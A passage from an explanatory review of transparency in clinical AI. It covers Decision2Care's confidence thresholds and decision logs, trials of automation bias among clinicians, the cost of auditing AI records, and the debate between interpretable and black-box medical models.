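After each work-up, the model also answers yes or no to whether the proposed diagnosis is the main reason for the admission. The researchers treated the answer as the agent's confidence and set a threshold of 0.70, which kept about half of the cases and sent the rest to a clinician.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 265 | 4 | 269 |
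| Sent to a clinician | 210 | 67 | 277 |

Of the diagnoses Decision2Care kept, 98.5% were correct, and a clinician who checked the others would find an error in about one in four. MIRA-v2 measures confidence by running each case five times and comparing the diagnoses. When it kept the same number of cases, it made three to nine errors, depending on the LLM. Its five runs cost $103 to $399 for all 546 patients, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care.

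Appendicitis accounts for much of this success. Decision2Care kept 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases and diagnosed all of them correctly. Of the other 398 patients, it kept 139, or 35%, and diagnosed 97% of those correctly. It kept only one of the 21 pneumonia cases and none of the 13 heart failure cases. A hospital with a smaller share of appendicitis patients would have more cases to check.

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a small model that could run inside a hospital. After each consultation, they gave it only the findings, without its own reasoning or diagnosis, and had it rate whether they were sufficient for a diagnosis. In the half of the emergency cases with the highest ratings, 98.9% of diagnoses were correct.

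Qiu and colleagues required the lower confidence bound on the agent's accuracy to reach 95% before it could handle any cases without a clinician's check. For patients with acute abdominal pain, meeting this requirement took five runs per case. Clinicians had to check every case in consultations across many specialties and in liver cancer records without the imaging. Repeating the runs didn't help when key evidence was missing, because the model made the same mistake each time.

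### What a probability of 0.7 means

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Decision2Care's confidence is not well calibrated, since it averaged 0.65 although 86.5% of the diagnoses were correct. Bao and colleagues use the confidence only to rank cases, and they say a hospital would have to validate its own thresholds.

Other tests of decision models support this caution. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) adapted an open decision model to medicine. It was very good at ranking hospital patients by their risk of death, with an AUC of 0.926, but its probabilities were off by 0.286 on average. Adjusting them with 50 to 200 local cases reduced the error to 0.007 without changing the ranking. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that none of the decision models it tested had a practical advantage in calibration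 over GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary LLM.

The threshold for acting is also a judgment about harm. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) gave LLMs a triage problem in which a missed emergency costs ten times as much as an unnecessary visit. If p is the probability of an emergency, sending the patient to the emergency department minimizes the expected cost when:

10p > 1 − p, so p > 1/11 ≈ 0.09

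A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad. The comparison with Decision2Care is loose, because its question is whether to order a test, and the answer may already take some of the costs into account. But the log makes the threshold visible, and a hospital can try a different one. When Bao and colleagues raised the threshold for recommending procedures from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of recommendations that matched what the hospital had done rose from 43% to 58%, but the share of the hospital's procedures that the agent recommended fell from 62% to 30%.

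### The four confident errors

Bao and colleagues examined the four wrong diagnoses that the agent had kept.

| Recorded diagnosis | Agent's diagnosis | Diagnosis without the imaging report |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Cholecystitis | Still wrong |
| Cholecystitis | Gallstones without cholecystitis | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Bleeding into the abdomen | Correct |

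In each case, the agent's confidence jumped from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a particular imaging report arrived. The researchers then removed the report and had the model choose again.

The patient with pancreatitis had an ultrasound report that described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering lipase or amylase. When the researchers added the lipase result from the hospital's records, the diagnosis stayed the same, but the agent's confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. A hospital could add a rule to the controller that always orders lipase for upper abdominal pain, which would have been enough to get this diagnosis checked.

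It is questionable whether the agent's answer for the patient with bleeding was an error. The CT scan was taken the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, and it did show blood. The agent coded what the report described, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation. A reviewer might decide that the agent's only mistake was to give a different kind of diagnosis from the one the benchmark required.

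Removing the report showed what each error depended on, but it isn't a way to fix errors, because nobody would know in advance which report to remove, and CT reports were the most valuable evidence overall. The audit also covered only four of the 71 errors in that run. The other 67 would have gone to a clinician and may have had more complicated causes.

### When the decisive results are false

The researchers also ran the agent on altered records to see whether its confidence would fall when the evidence was poor. In one set of runs they withheld the history, and in another they replaced the decisive results with normal ones, such as a normal lipase for a patient with pancreatitis. The figures are averages over five runs.

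| Record | Accuracy, all cases | Cases kept | Accuracy, kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.5% | 49.7% | 98.4% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Decisive results made normal | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

When it received false normal results, the agent sent nearly all cases to a clinician. It kept about 23 per run and got three or four of those wrong, so the number of confident errors didn't rise. But its confidence was now little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.57).

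The low accuracy isn't a failure in itself, because to score as correct the agent had to give the original diagnosis despite evidence against it. A careful doctor would also hesitate to diagnose pancreatitis in a patient whose lipase and scans were all normal. The test shows that the diagnoses depend on the decisive results and that the agent becomes less confident when those results are missing or contradictory. It is weaker evidence about how the agent handles a single mistaken report that fits the rest of the record, which is closer to what happened with the ultrasound.

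### What the log leaves out

A reviewer can see from the log that the ultrasound report changed the diagnosis, but not why the model gave that report so much weight. She could test whether the phrase "compatible with acute cholecystitis" was responsible by deleting only those words and rerunning the case, but she still wouldn't know why it outweighed the rest of the record. An LLM's written reasoning would at least include an explanation, though it might be false.

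A reader also can't tell from the log whether the agent overlooked a disease that wasn't among the options, because only listed options get a probability. The 0.96 for pulmonary embolism came from a question whose 13 options included the right answer.

Faults in how the model weighs evidence are also hard to repair. A clinician can change a rule in the controller, but the model makes most of the important judgments. Replacing Jev with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general LLM, raised accuracy on cholecystitis from 78% to 88% but lowered it on pulmonary embolism from 92% to 71% and on urinary tract infection from 82% to 52%, although these last two groups had only 15 and 18 patients.

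A reviewer can rerun a case only if she has the same model. Bao and colleagues used version 1.13.0 of Jev and report that version 1.14.0 was slightly less accurate, at 85.6%. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026), a small test of Jev on 30 invented patients, didn't record the version in its results, so nobody can be sure of repeating it exactly. A hospital can avoid depending on the vendor by running an open model itself. Qwen and another open model ran on a single desktop machine and were about as accurate overall as Jev.

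### Treatment and the risk of dying

Decision2Care logs its treatment decisions in the same way. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. A check flagged ceftriaxone because of the allergy, and then flagged the agent's next choice, cefazolin. The agent settled on metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, and a reviewer can follow all three attempts.

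An LLM judge rated 88% of the system's drug decisions as consistent with guidelines, compared with 59% to 80% for MIRA-v2 and 81% for the care doctors documented on the first day. These figures cover only patients whom every agent diagnosed correctly, so they don't count the harm from treating the wrong disease.

To predict deaths, the agent chooses which records to read and updates its estimate after each one. For a woman with bleeding in the brain who later died, it raised the estimated probability of death within 30 days from 0.55 to 0.79 after reading her CT report. For a man with the same condition who survived, it lowered the estimate from 0.60 to 0.08 after reading that he was awake and following instructions.

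Three intensive care doctors reviewed the logs of 72 such predictions without knowing what had happened to the patients. They rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of their 216 reviews. But the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes, and 33 of the 72 predictions about survival to 90 days were wrong. The doctors must therefore have rated a wrong prediction as at least defensible in 65 or more of 99 reviews, even if they did the same for every correct prediction in the other 117. Some of the wrong predictions may have been reasonable given the records available at the time. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three doctors had made the same mistake before they saw the agent's answer.

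## Whether clinicians catch errors when they can see the reasons

A clinician at the bedside reads a decision path before acting, often in a minute or two and without knowing how the case will end. A safety team reads it days or months later, usually because something went wrong, and can rerun the case or compare it with hundreds of others.

In the chest-pain case, the investigator already knows about the heart attack, so the "no" at node 3 stands out. A nurse approving the tool's replies before they went out would see the same row among those of dozens of other patients, most of them correct. A log could help the investigator a great deal without helping the nurse, so evidence about one use doesn't carry over to the other. Almost all the experiments study use during patient care.

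### A model biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the University of Michigan published one of the largest studies, a randomized one, in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

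Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a post-hoc explanation with each prediction, a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

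| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. This is striking because, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realize that thin bone goes with old age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. A rule that read "aged 80 or over: pneumonia likely" would have made those steps unnecessary. The study is therefore good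 evidence against relying on heatmaps but much weaker evidence against rules that a clinician can read.

Heatmaps don't seem to add much even when nobody has tampered with the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of which parts of the scan had influenced it. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

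### Accepting advice without checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms as giving the clearest experimental estimate of this bias in medicine. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built their trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

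| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half of its accuracy.

Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can also be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, all 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unmodified recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and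 the second averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

That figure probably understates the harm on the altered cases. If it is an average over all six cases and the three unaltered ones contributed nothing to the gap, the loss on the three altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never looked at the advice.

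Errors also get past clinicians in ordinary practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool built into the medical records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful recommendations from the LLM in 115 of them. In 67 of those cases (58%), the recommendation appeared in the final notes. The tool also helped in 118 cases, where the final notes no longer contained a risk present in the clinician's first version.

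### Three ways of presenting the same model's advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) varied whether doctors saw the LLM's reasons, unlike the LLM studies above. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group had no LLM. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the output.

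| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM, percentage points | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation, as well as the diagnosis, was correct. In the last row, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation.

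In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. The study concludes that seeing the reasoning did help radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, which is true in comparison with the ranked list.

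Some of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when it reasoned step by step, and since radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, that case could account for up to 4.5 points. The researchers still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where the advice was most likely to matter. The figures for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because each format had only four to seven wrong cases, and these differed somewhat between formats.

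The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. Showing clinicians a log like Decision2Care's, which gives a probability for every listed option, could have the same effect. But the lists in the trial had no probabilities, and nobody knows whether adding them would make readers more or less careful.

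### Citations that seem to fit

A doctor can also check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an LLM's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

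The physician was right and the LLM was wrong in only 48 cases, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

| Physician's view of the citations | Cases | Kept her own correct answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supported the LLM's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) | 2 |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) | 15 |

Checking the sources helped when the physician found that they didn't support the answer, but when they seemed to support it, checking made matters worse or at least didn't help. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The guideline passage on stable angina in the chest-pain case is an example, and a busy doctor could easily take it as confirmation.

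The citations probably don't explain the whole difference between 92% and 35%. The researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the LLM's answer. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its citations higher, although the instructions were to judge the two separately.

### Fluent text and short steps

A well-written rationale may strengthen automation bias. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that step-by-step text makes a model seem to think, and that people defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They then let its advice replace their own weighing of the case instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence. The paper cites a study in which some participants, given an explanation that contradicted known medical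 facts, said that "the model must know something I don't".

This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, though some older evidence supports it. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that explanations written by an LLM made three doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were given. But agreement is only a problem when the diagnosis is wrong, and the radiologists in Spitzer's study didn't follow wrong diagnoses noticeably more often when they came with reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. Lack and colleagues want developers to stop giving users reasons for a model's outputs, but this evidence doesn't support going that far.

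Much of the worry about written reasoning is that it may be unfaithful to how the model reached its decision. But even a perfectly faithful account of a wrong decision, whether written reasoning or a decision path, helps only if the reader notices that the decision is wrong.

The case for short steps is that they are easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. A nurse verifying "exertional, relieved by rest, consistent with stable angina, non-urgent" has to reconstruct the whole assessment and notice what is missing from it. To verify node 3, she only has to read the man's three-sentence message and determine whether he had any episode in the last 12 hours.

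A path could also make clinicians less likely to catch errors. A column of tidy answers may look more official than a paragraph, and a nurse who has approved 200 correct paths in a row may stop reading the rows. A tree that lacks a necessary question would also give her false reassurance.

No published trial appears to have directly compared a decision path with free-text reasoning, though one would not be hard to design. Clinicians would all see the same recommendations, with the same errors, but would be randomly assigned to see them with no explanation, with a paragraph of reasoning, or with a path that quoted the patient's words at each node. The trial would measure how often each group rejected wrong advice, how often it rejected correct advice, and how long these decisions took. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that a decision path protects patients at the bedside is a reasonable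 guess.

### Telling clinicians where to look

Another approach shows clinicians accuracy ratings instead of reasons. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

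This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, though only the traffic light could show a physician which cases needed a second look. The traffic light would fail if all three LLMs made the same mistake, and a green light might then make the physician less careful than no light would.

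A decision tree could apply the same idea to individual nodes. If several models gave different answers at node 3, the software could mark that row, and the nurse could check one question instead of a whole path.

### What clinicians want to know

Interviews suggest that many clinicians aren't looking for a full account of how a tool works. Mingels and Penders (November 2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted guidance on how to use and act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Which information clinicians found useful also depended on their role and setting. They learned what a tool was good for partly by experimenting with it, and they reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors.

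Sixteen people in one country can't represent the profession, and what people ask for doesn't always help them. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although their results differed between formats. Still, the interviews are consistent with giving the two kinds of reader different information. The full log, with its versions and probabilities, is for the safety team, while a clinician at the bedside may be better served by the one or two answers that would change the recommendation if they were wrong.

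A clinician also needs to know enough to recognize a wrong answer. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany, eight of whom used AI daily. They usually checked LLM answers against guidelines and other established sources, and many said their own knowledge was essential for noticing errors. Several thought general practitioners were especially exposed because they often work alone, without a senior colleague nearby. Three said they had been at risk of being strongly swayed by an answer. Readable steps would help such doctors most when a step concerns a fact in the patient's record, and least when it requires a judgment they haven't yet learned to make.

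### Oversight after launch

Errors that clinicians miss at the bedside have to be found later. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. According to the article, nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. The article doesn't identify the review, so its methods and choice of studies are hard to check. A hospital may also have oversight that a study doesn't mention, so the title's claim that deployment ends oversight is too strong.

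The gap in knowledge is better documented. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of reviews, says that researchers now have less need to argue for monitoring than to work out how to do it, for example which measurements should trigger action.

A safety team will miss errors if it reads only the logs of cases in which a clinician overruled the tool, as Noora Health's nurses do when they correct TRACE. When a clinician accepts wrong advice, the log looks the same as when both are right, so the team also has to read a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.

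### The hours that reading takes

No published study seems to have measured how long clinicians take to read decision logs, or how many staff a hospital needs for this. Experiments give a rough idea of how long a doctor would take to check the tool's answers. Chanda and colleagues estimated that their 16 questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, or 75 to 113 seconds each. That included time to answer each question alone first, but the software also highlighted the relevant sentences in the sources, which probably made checking faster. At that rate, a doctor who checked one answer for each of 25 patients a day would spend 31 to 47 minutes on it. If the tool saves her less time than that elsewhere, she will probably start skipping the check.

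For a safety team, the number of records depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share *f* of cases and the team reads *n* cases at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one patient in 500, the team has to read about 1,500 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. The panel in Kenya reviewed close to that number. Assuming three minutes per record, the reading would take 75 hours.

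One reader isn't enough, because doctors often disagree about what counts as an error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), another study of an LLM tool in Kenya, found that physicians' agreement on whether a record contained an error was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second reader would raise the 75 hours to 150, about a month of full-time work for one clinician, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. A decision path might reduce these disagreements, since two doctors are more likely to agree on whether a note mentions an episode this morning than on whether the care was adequate, but nobody has tested this either.

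LLMs could do some of the reading. In the same study, two LLMs agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another, with agreement scores of 0.28 and 0.31. But they rated the tool more favorably. The physicians' ratings implied that it had reduced treatment errors by 12.7%, while the LLMs' ratings implied reductions of 21.5% and 19.1%. A hospital could reasonably use an LLM to flag records for review, but it would still need clinicians with protected time to read those records and a random sample of the records the LLM didn't flag.

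## Whether transparency costs accuracy, and whether it should be required

Transparency gives clinicians and safety teams more to read, which takes time. It would also harm patients if transparent tools made more mistakes than black boxes. Researchers have argued for years about whether transparent tools are less accurate and, if so, which kind hospitals should choose. Most of that argument concerns prediction models, which estimate a single risk from a table of patient data, so only part of it applies to LLMs that read free text.

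### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use models that are interpretable by design instead of trying to explain black boxes afterward. When the data are a table of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, she sees little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

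Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offenses, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. An algorithm found those rules by minimizing:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short models also require fewer entries, which makes typing errors less likely. If people get 1% of entries wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the form when an LLM fills it in for a rule engine.

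Rudin also thinks post-hoc explanations can't make a black-box model trustworthy. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, but one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases.

Her evidence is weakest for the work that LLMs do. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, though she believes developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Free text poses the same difficulty as images, because something has to turn it into features first. Her argument therefore supports using rules in a tool like TRACE, but it doesn't show how a hospital could replace the LLM that supplies the rules' inputs.

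### London's case for proven reliability

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. He argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. London called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice", because some patients will get worse care if a hospital chooses a less accurate model for its simplicity.

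London wants regulators to restrict each black-box system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable. On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective was right about deaths under usual care, but nobody had validated it for deciding whom to send home.

The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of his argument. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, replies that a model's measured accuracy doesn't transfer to new settings as a drug trial's findings do. A model can fail because another hospital labels its data differently, treats different patients or uses a different camera. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did much worse at some hospitals than at others. A vendor can also replace an LLM overnight, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine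 doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to know how they can fail.

But the Epic case also supports London's position, because hospitals still needed to test the model on their own patients even though it was easy to interpret in principle.

Hatherley and his co-authors object instead that an accurate output helps a patient only if a clinician uses it well. A less accurate tool that clinicians understand could therefore do more good. They suggest that preferring black boxes may be the lethal prejudice.

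A readable tool that is less accurate than a black box could still lead to better final decisions, but it would have to help clinicians catch a much larger share of its errors. Suppose a black box is right for 92% of patients and a readable tool for 88%, and clinicians never reject correct advice. If clinicians correct 30% of the black box's errors, the final accuracy is 94.4%. To reach the same figure with the readable tool, they would have to correct 53% of its errors. Heatmaps have not produced an improvement close to that size, and nobody has tested whether decision paths do.

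Hatherley and colleagues also argue that designers should respect clinicians' preference for interpretable tools even if it is a prejudice, because a tool that clinicians avoid helps nobody. Patients may not share that preference. Participants in a citizens' jury that Hatherley and colleagues cite were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

### Ghassemi's objection to explaining single decisions

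Marzyeh Ghassemi and two other researchers argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general but can't show that its decision about one patient is sound. They wanted developers to rely on thorough validation instead. Cinà and colleagues summarize the objection by saying that a clinician often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for her patient, so she falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, she may assume that the model recognized a kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same pixels.

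Rudin gives a similar example, in which the heatmap for labeling a picture a husky looks almost the same as the heatmap for labeling it a flute. She and Ghassemi agree that these explanations are weak but disagree about the remedy.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. Entries in a patient's record have plain meanings, so a doctor who is told that a prediction rested on body mass index and glucose can judge whether those are good reasons, though she can't be sure that the model used them. They also argue that explanation and validation are compatible. Developers should validate every tool, and an explanation may reveal an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* goes further, arguing that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate, but the trials of heatmaps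 give that claim little support.

Ghassemi's objection still applies to the LLM's answer at each node of a decision path, though not to the path's rules.

### Three comparisons that people run together

A tool with rules can beat a tool without them for reasons that have nothing to do with transparency. The studies of LLM tools make three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Where to look | Result so far |
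|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules against no rules | TRACE, ALLMTS, MedGUIDE, Zhou and Chen's radiology graphs | Rules help, often a great deal |
| The same rules applied step by step against read as a whole | TRACE, ALLMTS, Zhou and Chen | Small differences, in both directions |
| A transparent tool against the best black box | Mostly prediction models; Decision2Care comes closest among LLM-era agents | Often a small gap on tables of data, little evidence on free text |

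The TRACE study showed that an LLM can also benefit from rules that are only in its prompt, without leaving a record of how it used them.

Comparing two tools that have the same rules shows how the record itself affects accuracy. Applying the rules step by step raised ALLMTS's score by about five percentage points but caused TRACE to miss four of 147 emergencies. A hospital that already has good rules therefore seems to give up little accuracy by having software apply them.

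Neither result shows whether a hospital should use a tree when a more accurate black box is available. Decision2Care was about five points less accurate than the best LLM agent it was tested against, but its logged choices also come from a black box. None of these studies ran the test needed to settle the question for triage. Researchers would have to run a tree-based tool and the strongest current LLM on the same real messages, let the LLM depart from the guideline, and score both by patient outcomes.

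### Prediction models compared

Researchers have compared readable and opaque prediction models many times. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and others reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression on clinical data. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning performed better, by enough to raise an AUC from 0.70 to about 0.77. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from flawed testing. However, the review counted single decision trees, which are readable, as machine learning, so it didn't strictly separate readable models from opaque ones.

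In *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation* (Simon, Trinkley and colleagues, 2022), deep learning clearly outperformed a readable model. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The study used the records of 35,639 hospital patients who had received at least one of 39 such drugs. On the test patients, a neural network with about 12 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.636 for the readable model.

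The readable model sorted patients into four groups by their diagnoses, such as heart disease or critical illness, and then used only the group and the number of high-risk drugs. The network received more than 10,000 diagnoses and drugs as inputs. A regression or a short list of rules could have used far more of that information and remained readable, but the study didn't include one. The result shows only how much accuracy this particular simplification lost, which isn't enough to support Rudin's critics.

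Simon and colleagues nevertheless found the simple model more useful clinically because it showed which drugs raised the risk in which kinds of patients. It also linked ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug known to lengthen the QT interval, to a lower risk, which should make a doctor suspicious. Doctors may give the drug mostly to less seriously ill patients, and the network could have learned this misleading pattern, like the one for asthma, without anyone noticing.

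Newer reviews sometimes compare results that aren't comparable. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of muscle stiffness after strokes and other injuries to the nervous system. Interpretable models were 74% to 96% accurate and black boxes 87% to 95%. They conclude that high performance doesn't require a black box, but these ranges come from different studies with different patients. The 74% comes from a study published in 1998, and the 96% comes from distinguishing stroke patients from healthy people, which is easier than grading the severity of their stiffness. All 22 studies had a high risk of bias, and none tested its model on patients from elsewhere.

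### Rules written by an LLM

Rudin admits that good readable models take time and expertise to build. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, gave that work to an LLM, which never sees a patient once the rules are finished. The method, MHL for short, works like this:

1. Software summarizes the training data and picks out features that seem to predict the outcome.
2. The LLM adds what it knows about each feature, including plausible thresholds.
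3. It writes the rules as a short program, with a comment giving the reason for each branch.
4. The software runs the program and returns its errors, including cases that an earlier version got right.
5. The LLM makes a small edit, and the cycle repeats.
6. The software keeps every valid version and selects the one that does best on separate validation data.

In one example, the first version of the program answered "yes" for nearly every patient. It caught 95% of true cases but correctly ruled out only 15% of the other patients. By the tenth version, the two rates were better balanced. An auditor can read each change and the LLM's stated reason for it. That reason may not reflect why the LLM made the change, but the program does exactly what its code specifies.

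Xu and colleagues say MHL performs about as well as the best existing methods. The table gives accuracy on two of their tasks, predicting depression from blood chemistry and predicting an outcome in critical care. Half of the test patients had the outcome, so guessing would score 50%. The explainable boosting machine is the kind of readable model that Caruana used for pneumonia.

| Task | Training patients | MHL | Explainable boosting machine | Best black box |
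|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Critical care | 1,000 | 70.8% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| Critical care | 3,000 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

With thousands of patients, MHL was well behind the best black box, by almost 13 percentage points on depression. Transparency doesn't explain most of that gap, because the other readable model came within four points of the best black box in every large sample. MHL's main success was in critical care with ten training patients, where the LLM's medical knowledge made up for the lack of data. A hospital might find that useful for a rare disease.

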